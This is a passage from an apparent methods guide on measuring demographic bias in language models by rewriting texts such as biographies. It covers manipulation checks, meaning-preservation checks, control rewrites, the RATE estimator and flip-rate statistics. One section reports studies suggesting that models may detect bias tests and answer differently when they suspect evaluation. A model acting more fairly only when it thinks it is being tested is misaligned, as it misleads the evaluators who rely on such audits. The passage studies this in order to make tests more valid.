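An "unknown" value adds a version that leaves the attribute unstated. If a model answers "surgeon" for 60% of the male versions, 58% of the unknown ones and 45% of the female ones, then 13 of the 15 percentage points between men and women appear when the text says that the person is a woman. For a fair comparison, the unknown version should also go through the second rewriting step, with an instruction to leave gender unclear, because the obfuscated text has been through one rewrite fewer than the other versions.

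But a model may assume an attribute even when the text states none. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models about the race of users whose prompts contained no racial cue, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, two small open models, inferred that nearly all the users were white, while GPT-5.2 mostly answered "Unknown". For the two small models, an unknown version is therefore close to a second white version. In the surgeon example, the model may have assumed that a surgeon of unstated gender was a man, which would explain why 58% is so close to 60%.

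### The manipulation check

A manipulation check tests whether readers notice the planted attribute. As in the leakage test, the most important reader is the model under test. Human readers are also useful because they show whether the text conveys the attribute that the tester will later say it conveys. The rewriter is a poor judge because it may recognise patterns in its own writing.

The model should answer in a fresh context, so that the question can't influence its decision about the person. The tester can ask, "Going only by this text, is the person a man or a woman, or is it impossible to tell?" and then ask what age and social class the person seems to be and how formal the writing is. If readers think Margaret is 60 and Martin is 35, the names need changing.

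Tonneau and colleagues ran this kind of check by asking each model whether the user was Black, white or unknown. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which the model answered "Black". The ranges for names cover the three lists.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

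These low figures matter because the race the model inferred usually predicted its answers better than the race the researchers had tried to convey. In the salary task, GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,240 more when it inferred that the user was Black rather than white, with the planted race held constant. The planted race made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that a test can miss a real effect when its cues go unnoticed, though it doesn't prove that the inference caused the higher figure.

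#### How much agreement is enough

The agreement that a test needs depends on how small an effect the tester wants to detect. Suppose a model's answers depend only on whether it takes the person to be Black. Let r₁ be the share of Black versions that it takes to be about a Black person, and r₀ the share of white versions that it wrongly takes that way. If these mistakes are unrelated to the rest of the text, then

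measured gap = (r₁ − r₀) × true gap.

If the model is right about 90% of each set, r₁ − r₀ is 0.8, and a true gap of 10 percentage points is measured as 8. If it is right about 70%, the measured gap is 4. With names that Llama 3.1 recognises 10% of the time, and no white person mistaken for Black, the measured gap is 1, which a test of ordinary size would probably miss. About 90% recognition in each version is therefore a reasonable target for cues meant to be clear. The rates should also be similar across groups. If a model recognises 90% of the Black names and 50% of the Hispanic ones, the same true penalty will look much smaller for Hispanic applicants.

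With human readers, the tester should distinguish agreement with the planted value from agreement between readers, since two readers can agree that Margaret's biography is about a man. A common measure of agreement between readers is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0.9 if two readers agree on 95% of texts and would agree on 50% by guessing. The experts who reviewed Zhang and colleagues' items reached 0.897, but they were judging whether the insertions broke the rules, not reporting which attribute they noticed.

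#### Refusing to guess and failing to notice

When GPT-5.2 answers "Unknown" about the race of a user called Tyrone, it may not have associated the name with a race, or it may have made the association but declined to infer the user's race from it. Tonneau and colleagues' question offered only three options, so the answers couldn't distinguish these two cases. This matters because the name may still affect a model's decision even when the model declines to name a race.

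Adding a fourth option, "I would rather not say", will reveal some refusals. The tester can also include texts that state the attribute outright. A model that answers "unknown" to these is either refusing or making basic errors, so its "unknown" about subtler texts is weak evidence that it didn't notice the attribute. OLMo 2 identified only 65.1% of the users whom the prompt explicitly described as Black.

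A better check is to remove the option to abstain. The tester shows the model Margaret's and Martin's biographies together, in both orders, and asks which is more likely to be about a woman. A model that is right much more than half the time can detect the cue, even if it abstained when it could. If the model does choose but is right no more often than chance, it probably hasn't noticed the cue.

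A cue can affect a model's answers even when the model truly fails to infer the attribute from it. OLMo 2 never inferred from AAVE that a user was Black, yet its answers to AAVE and standard English differed more than those of the other two models. It seems to have responded to the form of the language without connecting it to race. This is still a difference in how the model treats people who write in that dialect, but it would be wrong to call it an effect of perceived race.

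### Whether a conspicuous cue gives the test away

A cue that every model detects may also reveal that the prompt is a bias test. If a model responds more carefully when it detects a test, an explicitly stated attribute would pass the manipulation check and still make the model look less biased than it is.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found a pattern that fits this worry. It asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting financial help. When the requests differed only in names that signalled race, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised versions, the requests also described different hardships, and each group appeared equally often with each hardship. Equal splits fell to 2%, and the average gap between white people and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless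 of its direction, so random gaps didn't cancel out.

Lukk suggests that the models may have detected the test, but also offers two other explanations. Prompts that describe nearly identical people may resemble bias tests in the training data, so that a model reproduces the expected answer without inferring the prompt's purpose. Or the models may have been right to treat identical requests equally.

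A later experiment partly supports the last explanation. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent models rank applicants for jobs, credit and urgent medical care. The models gave equal ranks to all applicants whose files differed only in a name signalling race, but also to those whose files differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Equal treatment of otherwise identical files isn't specific to race, so it can't by itself show that a model is hiding a preference.

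Vohra and Ravikiran also showed each model its earlier request in a new session and asked what the request had been for. The answers depended heavily on the form of the question:

| What the model had been shown | Called it a bias test when choosing from a list | Called it a bias test in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Four identical files, names signalling different races | 100% | 89% |
| Four identical files, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
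| Four different files, names signalling different races | 70% | 2% |
| Four different files, names all from one group | 74% | 5% |
| One file | 10–96%, depending on the model | 0% |

The list of possible purposes included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", and the models often chose it even when the names were all from one group. Asking the model to state the purpose in its own words avoids suggesting the answer, although the model might suspect a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that a question chosen because it works well on one model can do little better than chance on another, so the tester should try several wordings.

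The last row is encouraging for rewriting tests, which show the model one version at a time. A model reading Martin's biography can't compare it with Margaret's. But Vohra and Ravikiran signalled race and gender only through names, and a biography containing the words "a Black man" might be easier to recognise as a test.

Other experiments show that drawing attention to a test can change a model's answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values affect their answers, and found that a note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias. Without the note, most of the models showed little sign of suspecting a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found a similar effect when they asked six open models to associate words with physical features such as a moustache. Prompts that mentioned gender or looked like test questions shifted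 the models from "he" towards "they". Gao and Kreiss argue that this doesn't require awareness of being tested, because models may have learned that texts about gender use "they" more often. Either way, the answers differ from those the model would give in ordinary use.

Subtler cues make a test harder to recognise, but they don't necessarily uncover more bias. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, which the models almost never described as bias tests in their own words, no difference between groups remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The rankings for credit and medical care were too imprecise to rule out small differences. Subtle cues also weaken the test because a name can't affect a model's answer if the model doesn't detect it.

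A biography with ordinary pronouns and a first name largely avoids this trade-off for gender, since the cues are both clear and expected. For race, the tester should use at least two kinds of cue, such as names and a stated label, and report the results separately, because an average would hide any disagreement between them. In 32.4% of cases in Tonneau and colleagues' data, a test with a single racial cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about which group the model favoured.

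## Checking that the rest still reads as the original

A manipulation check covers only the attribute that the rewriter was meant to change. If the rewriter also changes something else, such as by adding a research post only to Martin's biography, the tester may mistake the effect of this *off-target change* for an effect of gender.

Small additions can also change a model's answers. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, asked models to choose a pronoun for a person, then added a little context that should have had no bearing on the choice. The models' choices shifted a lot. A tester therefore can't assume that a phrase is harmless because it is unrelated to the task.

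### Five parts to check separately

Fryer and colleagues checked whether each rewritten comment was fluent and consistent, whether it still referred to the group, explicitly or implicitly, and whether it deserved the same label, toxic or non-toxic, as the original. They also rated how close its meaning was to the original's, on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the researchers rated the rewrites without knowing which method had produced each one. At least two rated each rewrite, and the third settled disagreements.

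The question about the group tests for leakage. Of the other three, they found similarity of meaning the hardest to define. A score of 4 meant that the rewriter had removed the reference and changed nothing else, and 3 meant that it had substituted a similar or neutral word. A score of 2 allowed minor additions and deletions, or a switch to another topic. They accepted scores of 2 or higher. For comments about Islam, raising the threshold to 3 would have cut the language model's pass rate from 62.3% to 39.3%, but word substitution's only from 84.5% to 84%. The lower threshold suited an exploratory search for problems in a classifier. For comparing a male and a female version, 3 is the more sensible minimum, since a minor addition to one of them could change the answer.

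A rewrite can also keep its label without being fluent. When Fryer and colleagues deleted words about Islam, 99.5% of the results kept their label but only 46.6% were fluent. One comment had complained that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim", and the deletion left three pairs of empty quotation marks in place of those words.

For biographies, it helps to divide meaning further, because a rewriter that drops facts needs different instructions from one that invents them.

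| Part | What the tester asks | Example of a failure in Martin's biography |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Is the text grammatical and consistent? | "He lives in Leeds with her wife" |
| Facts kept | Is every fact that had to stay still there? | the work on diabetes is missing |
| Nothing invented | Does every claim come from the original? | he now "leads a team" |
| Same correct answer | Would a well-informed reader still call him a nurse? | he has spent twenty years "performing" surgery |
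| Length and tone | Is the text as long, as formal and as admiring? | he is "an accomplished professional" |

The tester should compare each version with the original, and then the versions with each other. Under Matton and colleagues' length rule, a 100-word biography could have a 75-word female version and a 130-word male version, and both would pass.

### Asking people whether two texts deserve the same answer

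A biography comes with a recorded occupation, but for many tasks people have to judge whether two versions of a text should still get the same answer. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers in the United States to make this judgment about online comments. The researchers changed the group mentioned in each comment by replacing words from a list, using a trained rewriting system ("style transfer"), or prompting GPT-3. Each method supplied 240 pairs, divided equally between changes of gender, race and religion, and nine workers judged each of the 720 pairs.

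The main question was whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. Workers could answer that the two must be treated alike, that deleting either one alone was acceptable, or that deleting one particular comment would require deleting the other but not vice versa. They also compared the comments' content, factual accuracy and grammar. Pilot runs had attracted bots and people who misunderstood the task, so Dorner and colleagues admitted only workers who got nine of ten easy pairs right. Each batch of 11 pairs included another easy one as an attention check, and workers had to explain one of their answers in writing.

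| Majority verdict of the nine workers | Word replacement | Style transfer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the two differently is unfair | 97.5% | 96.2% | 93.7% |
| Content is otherwise preserved | 100% | 91.2% | 87.9% |
| Neither is more factually correct | 84.1% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Neither is more grammatical | 99.1% | 97.9% | 98.3% |

Word replacement scored best on content and worst on factual accuracy, a difference that a single score for "meaning" would not have shown. It changed "white house" to "black house" and called Obama white, which made the comments false but kept every other word.

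The majority verdicts also hide a good deal of disagreement. Only 83% to 86% of individual answers said that different treatment would be unfair. Dorner and colleagues later went back to 500 pairs that one worker had judged to deserve equal treatment. A trained classifier had agreed, but with little confidence. When they collected two more opinions on each pair, the majority disagreed with the first worker on 47% of them. These pairs were chosen because they were doubtful, but one reader is not enough for a reliable verdict on such cases, where a tester needs it most.

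Sometimes the correct answer changes even when the rewrite is faithful. The comment "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" is harmless, but workers often objected when "Hindus" replaced "boys", because the question then sounds mocking. A toxicity classifier may be right to score the two versions differently. This problem mainly affects comments and messages, since biographies are rarely mocking.

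### What each instrument can detect

The tester can avoid much of the checking by making a neutral copy of each version. Replacing Margaret and Martin with "M.", "she" and "he" with "they", and the choirs and spouses with neutral terms makes the two biographies identical, and a character-by-character comparison can confirm that nothing else differs. Constrained edits will usually pass this check. Free rewriting will leave some differences, but the neutral copies are still better for judging them, because neither a person nor a model can expect different things of a man and a woman when the gender is hidden. The tester needs the real versions only to judge fluency.

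*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Counted in words, the distance between Margaret's and Martin's 33-word biographies is five. Changing "over twenty years" to "over two years" in Martin's would raise it only to six, even though the change removes most of his experience. A large distance is good evidence of wholesale rewriting, but a small one is little evidence that the meaning is unchanged. BLEU, one of the two similarity scores that Fryer and colleagues used to filter rewrites automatically, has the same weakness because it measures how many short runs of words two texts share.

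*Embedding similarity* gets around exact wording. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Texts with related meanings score close to 1, so changing "spouse" to "partner" barely lowers the score, while a biography that no longer covers its subject scores low. But because the list of numbers summarises the whole passage, changing "twenty" to "two" barely affects it. "Assisted at operations" also scores close to "performed operations" because people use the two phrases in similar contexts. BERTScore, the other filter, matches individual words instead of whole passages, but it still rates phrases used in similar contexts as similar. Fryer and colleagues required at least 0.5 on both scores, but they tuned that threshold on their own material, so a tester shouldn't copy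 it.

An *entailment* model estimates whether one text must be true if another is. Running it in both directions separates inventions from omissions. Suppose the original says that M. has spent over twenty years "in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes", and the rewrite says "performing weight loss surgery". The original doesn't entail the rewrite, because M. may never have operated on anyone. The rewrite doesn't entail the original either, because two fields of work are missing. Checking works best one sentence at a time, because a single invented clause can get lost in a long text. The main weakness is that such models can accept claims that are merely likely, so one that associates surgery with operating may miss the invented "performing". Entailment is also a poor test of whether the tone has changed.

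*Questions about the facts* work well for checking dates, numbers and qualifications. The tester writes questions from the original, such as "How long has M. worked in these fields?", and has a model answer them from each version alone, with "the text doesn't say" as an option. Comparing the answers catches the change from twenty years to two, but misses anything the questions don't cover. To catch details that the rewrite invented, the tester can also write questions from the rewrite and have the model answer them from the original.

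*Blind side-by-side reading* is the best way to check tone. Readers see two texts in random order, without knowing which is the original or which version was the man's, and mark every difference they think matters. The tester can also show them the neutral copies of the male and female versions and ask which person sounds more accomplished. If the tone is equal, readers will pick the copy of the male version about half the time. But people tire and overlook small changes in long texts, so blind reading is a poor substitute for the questions about facts.

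A *language model as judge* can apply all five criteria at once. It should answer a separate question for each and quote the words it objects to, because an overall mark out of ten is impossible to verify. The judge may tend to make the same mistakes as the rewriter. A model that associates men with being surgeons might write "performing" in Martin's biography, and a judge with the same association might not flag it. A judge from a different model family reduces this risk, and the neutral copies reduce it further.

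#### Testing the judge

How well an automatic check agrees with human readers depends on the texts and on the kind of error. Dorner and colleagues trained a classifier, tiny by current standards, on 5,490 labelled pairs to predict whether people would want two comments treated alike. At its best setting, it correctly flagged 46.6% of the pairs that people thought could be treated differently and wrongly flagged 13.2% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 78.3%, slightly worse than the 78.8% it would have reached by always answering "alike". The experts who reviewed Zhang and colleagues' benchmark saw only items that GPT-5.2 had approved, so we can't tell from their verdicts how many good items the model had rejected.

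A tester can measure both kinds of mistake by deliberately damaging some good rewrites, for example by changing a number, dropping a clause or adding a promotion. The share of damaged texts that the judge rejects is its detection rate, and the share of undamaged texts that it rejects is its false alarm rate. Damaging equal numbers of male and female versions also shows whether the judge is stricter with one of them.

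### A pipeline of automatic checks

Karri and Mallireddy (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, used GPT-4 to write two gender-swapped paraphrases of each sentence for balanced training data. The pipeline automatically rejected paraphrases that were empty, ungrammatical, much longer than the original or nearly identical to another. It also rejected any that didn't show the intended gender, no longer matched their label, or were flagged by a detector as toxic or stereotyped. Where particular words weren't enough to determine the gender or the label, a classifier had to confirm it with at least 0.75 confidence. People then reviewed about 5% of the accepted paraphrases for fluency, stereotypes and the correct label.

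These checks do very little to test whether a rewrite keeps the facts of the original. The paper's abstract mentions a check of semantic similarity, but the detailed list of checks doesn't include one. In one of the paper's examples, bridesmaids help a bride zip up her wedding dress, and the rewrite has groomsmen help a man fasten his tie. This is fine as training data, and more natural than a groom in a dress, but a rewriting test that used it would compare two different events. The label check was also easy to pass. The task in the experiment was to predict whether a sentence mentioned cash, so a rewrite only had to keep the word "cash".

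A classifier trained on the paraphrases was right 99.1% of the time, with a gap of 1.9 percentage points between sentences about men and women. Training on the original sentences gave 96.7% and a gap of 7.2 points, while training on plain pronoun swaps gave 95.6% and a gap of 0.7. These results measure how useful the paraphrases were for training, but a classifier can learn well from sentences that have drifted from their originals. Karri and Mallireddy don't report how many paraphrases each check rejected.

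Using a classifier to confirm the label can hide the bias being tested for. Suppose it gives "nurse" a confidence of 0.80 for Margaret's biography and 0.70 for Martin's, although the two differ only in gender. A threshold of 0.75 would reject only Martin's, removing the kind of pair the test was meant to find. Using the model under test as the filter would be even worse, because keeping only the versions it labels correctly would remove every pair with different answers and make any model look unbiased. The label check should therefore run on the neutral copies or rely on people who know the field.

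### Why accurate predictions are not enough

Cotta and Maddison checked preservation only indirectly. To rule out that OOC prompting was turning texts into noise, they compared the model's final predictions with and without the rewriting on 200 randomly chosen texts from each collection. They used macro F1, which combines how many cases of each answer the model finds with how often it is right when it gives that answer, and averages the result over the answers. On average, rewriting changed the score by no more than 0.05, and the largest change was 0.10, for gpt-4-turbo on toxic comments. They left out the yes/no questions about a person, which have no correct answer, so they did not test preservation for those. The abstract of their 2025 journal version mentions no separate check of the rewrites.

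For biographies, comments and clinical notes, a stable F1 is weaker evidence than it looks that the rest of the text was preserved, because the rewriter received the model's prediction as secret information. A rewriter could discard every biography and write a stock one about a typical nurse or surgeon to match the prediction. The model would then make the same prediction, and F1 would not change. The product reviews are a fairer test because the secret information there did not include an answer.

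F1 also pools the male and female versions. If the rewriter makes men's biographies sound more surgical and women's less so, the model will classify male surgeons and female nurses more accurately but female surgeons and male nurses less accurately, and the overall score may hardly change. Losing a fact that doesn't help separate nurses from surgeons, such as the honours degree, won't affect the score either, though it would matter to a tester who reused the same biographies to study hiring.

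### Dropping failed versions

Even a perfect check can bias a test if the tester handles the failures badly. Suppose a test uses 1,000 biographies, 500 of surgeons and 500 of nurses, each with a female and a male version. The rewriter plays down surgery in the female versions of 120 surgeons' biographies and adds it to the male versions of 40 nurses' biographies, so 12% of the female versions and 4% of the male versions fail the check. The model under test ignores gender and labels every acceptable text correctly.

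| | Female versions left | Labelled "surgeon" | Male versions left | Labelled "surgeon" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop only the failed versions | 880 | 380 (43.2%) | 960 | 500 (52.1%) | 8.9 points |
| Drop both versions of the biography | 840 | 380 (45.2%) | 840 | 380 (45.2%) | 0 |

Dropping only the versions that fail the check creates a gap of almost nine percentage points between women and men, even for a model with no bias, because the remaining women's biographies describe different careers from the remaining men's. If one version fails, every version of that text therefore has to be dropped, including any that leaves the attribute unstated. The same rule applies to impossible versions, such as a pregnant man.

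Dropping these pairs keeps the comparison fair, but it removes 160 of the 1,000 biographies, so the result describes only the other 840. The dropped biographies may be the ones in which gender matters most. If the model's answers differ within 42 of the 840 remaining pairs, the rate is 5%. For the full 1,000, the rate could be anywhere from 4.2%, if the model would have given the same answer to both versions in every missing pair, to 20.2%, if it would have given different answers in all of them. A tester who drops 16% of the texts should report that range.

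It is better to lose fewer texts to failed rewrites. In 105 of 200 failed cases, Fryer and colleagues found a plausible alternative among up to 15 other attempts by the model. But retrying only the failed version introduces another difference, since the women's texts will more often be the best of several attempts and the men's the first. If one version fails, the rewriter should produce every version of that text again.

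### An acceptance protocol

1. Before any rewriting, list the facts that must stay and the cues that may change, and fix the pass marks. Choosing them after seeing the model's answers invites the tester to keep the convenient pairs.
2. Produce all versions of a text together, and make a neutral copy of each.
3. Compare the neutral copies with each other. If they are identical, the versions can differ only in the planted cues, but they may still share an error, so compare one copy with a neutral copy of the original.
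4. Where the copies differ, or depart from the original, use the questions about facts and entailment in both directions. Have a judge from another model family examine the remaining differences, with the texts in both orders.
5. Reject a version that is ungrammatical, has lost or gained a relevant fact, or no longer has the same correct answer. Reject the set if one version is, say, more than 10% longer than another.
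6. After a rejection, rewrite the whole set once. If any version fails again, drop the set.
7. Have at least three people read a random sample of the accepted sets, blind, and a smaller sample of the rejected ones. If they find no fault in 100 accepted sets, the true rate of faulty sets is probably below 3%. The comparison of answers still has to correct for whatever small changes remain.
8. Report the failure rate for each value of the attribute, separately for surgeons and nurses, along with the number of sets dropped.

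## Comparing the answers and separating out the rewriter's own effect

Rewritten versions of a biography can pass every check and still read differently from the human-written original. The tested model may respond to that difference as well as to gender. The tester's choice of which versions to compare determines how much the two effects mix.

### What each comparison can show

In this invented example, a model scores each version of Maria's biography from 0 to 100 for a management post. One rewrite adds 7 points because the prose is smoother, and a second adds 1 more. The model scores a woman 3 points lower than a person of unstated gender, and a man 2 points higher.

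| Version | Number of rewrites | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Maria) | 0 | 60 |
| Control rewrite (still Maria) | 1 | 67 |
| Obfuscated (M.) | 1 | 70 |
| Gender left unclear | 2 | 71 |
| Female (Margaret) | 2 | 68 |
| Male (Martin) | 2 | 73 |

The obfuscated version of Maria's biography scores 10 points more than the original, but 7 of those points come from the smoother prose, so comparing these two versions overstates the penalty for being a woman. A control rewrite separates the two effects. The same rewriter paraphrases the biography but keeps Maria's name, her pronouns and every other sign of her gender. The obfuscated version scores 3 points more than this control, and that difference is the effect of hiding her gender.

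*Obfuscated against planted* shows the effect of adding a gender. Martin scores 3 points more than M., but 1 of those points comes from the extra rewrite. Compared with the version that was also rewritten twice but leaves gender unclear, Martin scores 2 points higher and Margaret 3 points lower.

Comparing *one planted value against another* gives a gap of 5 points between Margaret and Martin. This gap needs no correction for the smoother prose that rewriting produces, because both texts went through the same two rewrites. It should be the main result of most tests, if the rewriter treats both genders alike.

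The model should see only one version per call. *Beyond the Name* (2026) had models compare two versions of a résumé side by side. When a tie was an option, seven of the nine models chose it at least 94% of the time. When the models had to pick one, they overwhelmingly picked whichever came first. In these forced choices, candidates from other groups also seemed to be selected only 0.39 times as often as an Anglo candidate, but the difference disappeared once the models could declare a tie. Vohra and Ravikiran found that coming first in a list helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference they measured.

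### Models' preference for machine-written text

In hiring, it is realistic to worry that a model will favor smoother prose. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had each of nine models write a summary from the rest of the résumé, then choose between its own summary and the original. After an adjustment for length, tone and other measurable features of the writing, the larger models still preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means a model picked its own summary 91% of the time.

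Xu and colleagues also tried a version closer to a rewriting test, in which the models only improved the wording of the existing summary. Most models still preferred the revised text. The gaps were generally smaller, though for some models they exceeded 90 points.

These percentages are a poor guide to how many points a rewrite would add to a score, because a forced choice can turn a slight but consistent preference into a nearly unanimous result. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had small open models separately score the résumés of 102 invented candidates. They changed the wording or layout without changing the qualifications, and checked whether pairs of candidates kept the same order. The order changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, polishing the prose alone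 changed the order in 40.4%.

Both résumés in a pair had been rewritten in the same way, so an equal bonus for every candidate would have cancelled out. Unless the changes in the results were noise, the new wording must have helped some candidates more than others. Some of these changes were small, since moving from a tie to a one-point lead counted as a change.

Using a different model as the rewriter may not remove a model's preference for machine-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and machine-written descriptions. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. On average, a model's preference for its own text was only 1.9 percentage points stronger than its preference for other models'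 text, and the difference could have been chance. Xu and colleagues found more variation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, preferred its own summaries to those of two other models. Telling a model to disregard who wrote the text also helps only partly. This instruction reduced GPT-4o's preference for its own summaries from 82 to 61 points.

Models don't always prefer machine-written text. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models comparing unlabeled human-written and machine-written literary passages picked the machine-written one 49.5% of the time. The size of the effect therefore depends on the kind of text, so a tester can't apply a correction from another study.

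### Making a fair control rewrite

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. As a control, they paraphrased one sentence of each question instead, and the model changed its answer on 14.1%. Without the control, the result would have suggested that the model was sensitive to gender, but it may have been about equally sensitive to any change in the text.

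The control paraphrase should change about as many words as the edit it controls for. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their condition at home. Paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of the answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. A heavy paraphrase would therefore make a light gender edit look harmless. To avoid this, they measured what share of each text the gender edit changed and asked for a paraphrase within half a percentage point of that share. If 50 attempts didn't produce one, they used the closest that didn't exceed that share.

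*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) includes an instruction to reword and restructure a résumé without adding or removing qualifications, keeping the length within 10% and the number of jobs the same. A tester could adapt it for a control rewrite by adding that all cues to the protected attribute must stay, and by deleting the request for "clean, beautiful formatting", since Chen and Xiao found that layout affects scores too.

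A control can also hide a real effect. If some paraphrases accidentally change the meaning, the model's answers should change too, and the effect of gender will look small by comparison. Small samples make a real effect even harder to detect. Yang and colleagues re-ran 70 decision questions like those used by Cotta and Maddison. Describing the person as Black rather than white shifted the log-odds of Llama 3.1 70B by a full unit, but neither this nor any of the 13 other demographic changes differed significantly from the control. With so few questions, that result doesn't rule out a substantial effect of race.

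### Rewriting twice: the RATE method

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to cancel the rewriter's effect without a separate control. They studied how much the scores that reward models give a language model's responses during training depend on attributes such as length. The same calculation works for any model that outputs a score.

Let y be a text and w its attribute, with 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. R(y) is the score, and Re(y, w) is the text after the rewriter has given it attribute w. Let y(w) be the ideal version, which differs from the original only in the attribute. The *rewriting error* is

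ε(w) = R(Re(y, w)) − R(y(w)).

Nobody can calculate this error directly, because the ideal version isn't available.

The *single-rewrite estimator* compares the original with one rewrite:

- for a woman's biography: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))
- for a man's biography: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

Only one of the two texts contains the rewriter's changes, so their effect ends up in the result. The *double-rewrite estimator* replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

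- for a woman's biography: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- for a man's biography: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The rewriter turns Maria's biography into a man's, then turns that version back into a woman's. The tester subtracts the score of the man's version from the score of the new woman's version, and doesn't use the original's score. Averaging these differences over the women's biographies gives the effect of gender for those texts, and averaging over the men's biographies gives the effect for that group. The overall effect is the average of the two, weighted by the number of biographies in each group.

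#### The typo example

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". They had GPT-4o rewrite it to start with a consonant, then with a vowel again, and GPT-4o also corrected the typos.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
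|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would mean that the reward model gives reviews lower scores for starting with a vowel. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. Across the whole collection, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

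The same problem can occur with real biographies, without anyone adding typos. If the women's biographies in a collection are less polished than the men's, a single rewrite improves them more, and the extra improvement looks like an effect of gender.

#### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues proved that the double-rewrite estimate is right on average if two assumptions hold:

- **The rewriter's other changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.** It is equally likely to fix a typo or add a compliment whether it is writing about a man or a woman.
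- **These changes add to the score separately.** The score is the sum of one part that depends on the attribute and on features that rewriting never alters, and another part that depends on features that rewriting may alter, such as typos.

The average score of each version is the part due to gender plus the average effect of the rewriter's other changes. That average effect is the same for the woman's and the man's versions, so subtracting one average score from the other leaves only the effect of gender.

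Stereotyped additions violate the first assumption. Suppose the model under test ignores gender but gives 3 points for leadership. The rewriter adds "leads a team" whenever it writes about a man, and removes it when it changes the biography back to a woman's. The double-rewrite estimate is then −3 for every biography, whether the original was about a man or a woman, so the model seems to penalise women. A larger sample won't correct the error, because it goes in the same direction every time. The comparison between Margaret and Martin has the same weakness, and a control rewrite can't detect it because it never changes the gender.

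The tester can detect the rewriter's own effect by comparing the scores of the neutral copies from the earlier checks. The copy of the man's version still contains "leads a team" and scores 3 points higher than the copy of the woman's version. This difference must come mainly from the stereotyped addition. The tester can rewrite the pair or, if the second assumption holds, subtract the 3 points from the measured gap.

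The second assumption fails if a model rewards polished prose more in men's biographies than in women's. The estimate then applies to polished biographies and may not hold for the originals. The assumption also fails for many yes-or-no decisions, because hints of nursing added by the rewriter can make the answer "nurse" for both genders.

Reber and colleagues tested real attributes such as sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness, but no demographic ones. GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it changes the first letter. The typo experiment therefore satisfies the first assumption almost by design, and doesn't show that a rewriter makes the same incidental changes to men's and women's biographies.

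### Counting the answers that change

When the model outputs a label rather than a score, the simplest measure is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the two versions get different answers. It should always come with the direction of the flips. Here are three possible results for 50 surgeons, each with a male and a female version:

| Result | "Surgeon" only as a man | "Surgeon" only as a woman | Flip rate | Gap between men and women |
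|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 16% | 16 points |
| B | 12 | 4 | 32% | 16 points |
| C | 8 | 8 | 32% | 0 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the pairs that flipped. If gender makes no difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way. All eight flips in result A went the same way, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The 16 flips in result B split 12 to 4, and a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Result A is therefore much stronger evidence of bias than B, although the gap is the same.

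Result C has no average gap, but the model may still treat individuals differently. It might favour men when a biography mentions heart surgery and women when it mentions children's surgery, so that the effects cancel out. Its answers might also be inconsistent.

#### Repeated calls as a noise floor

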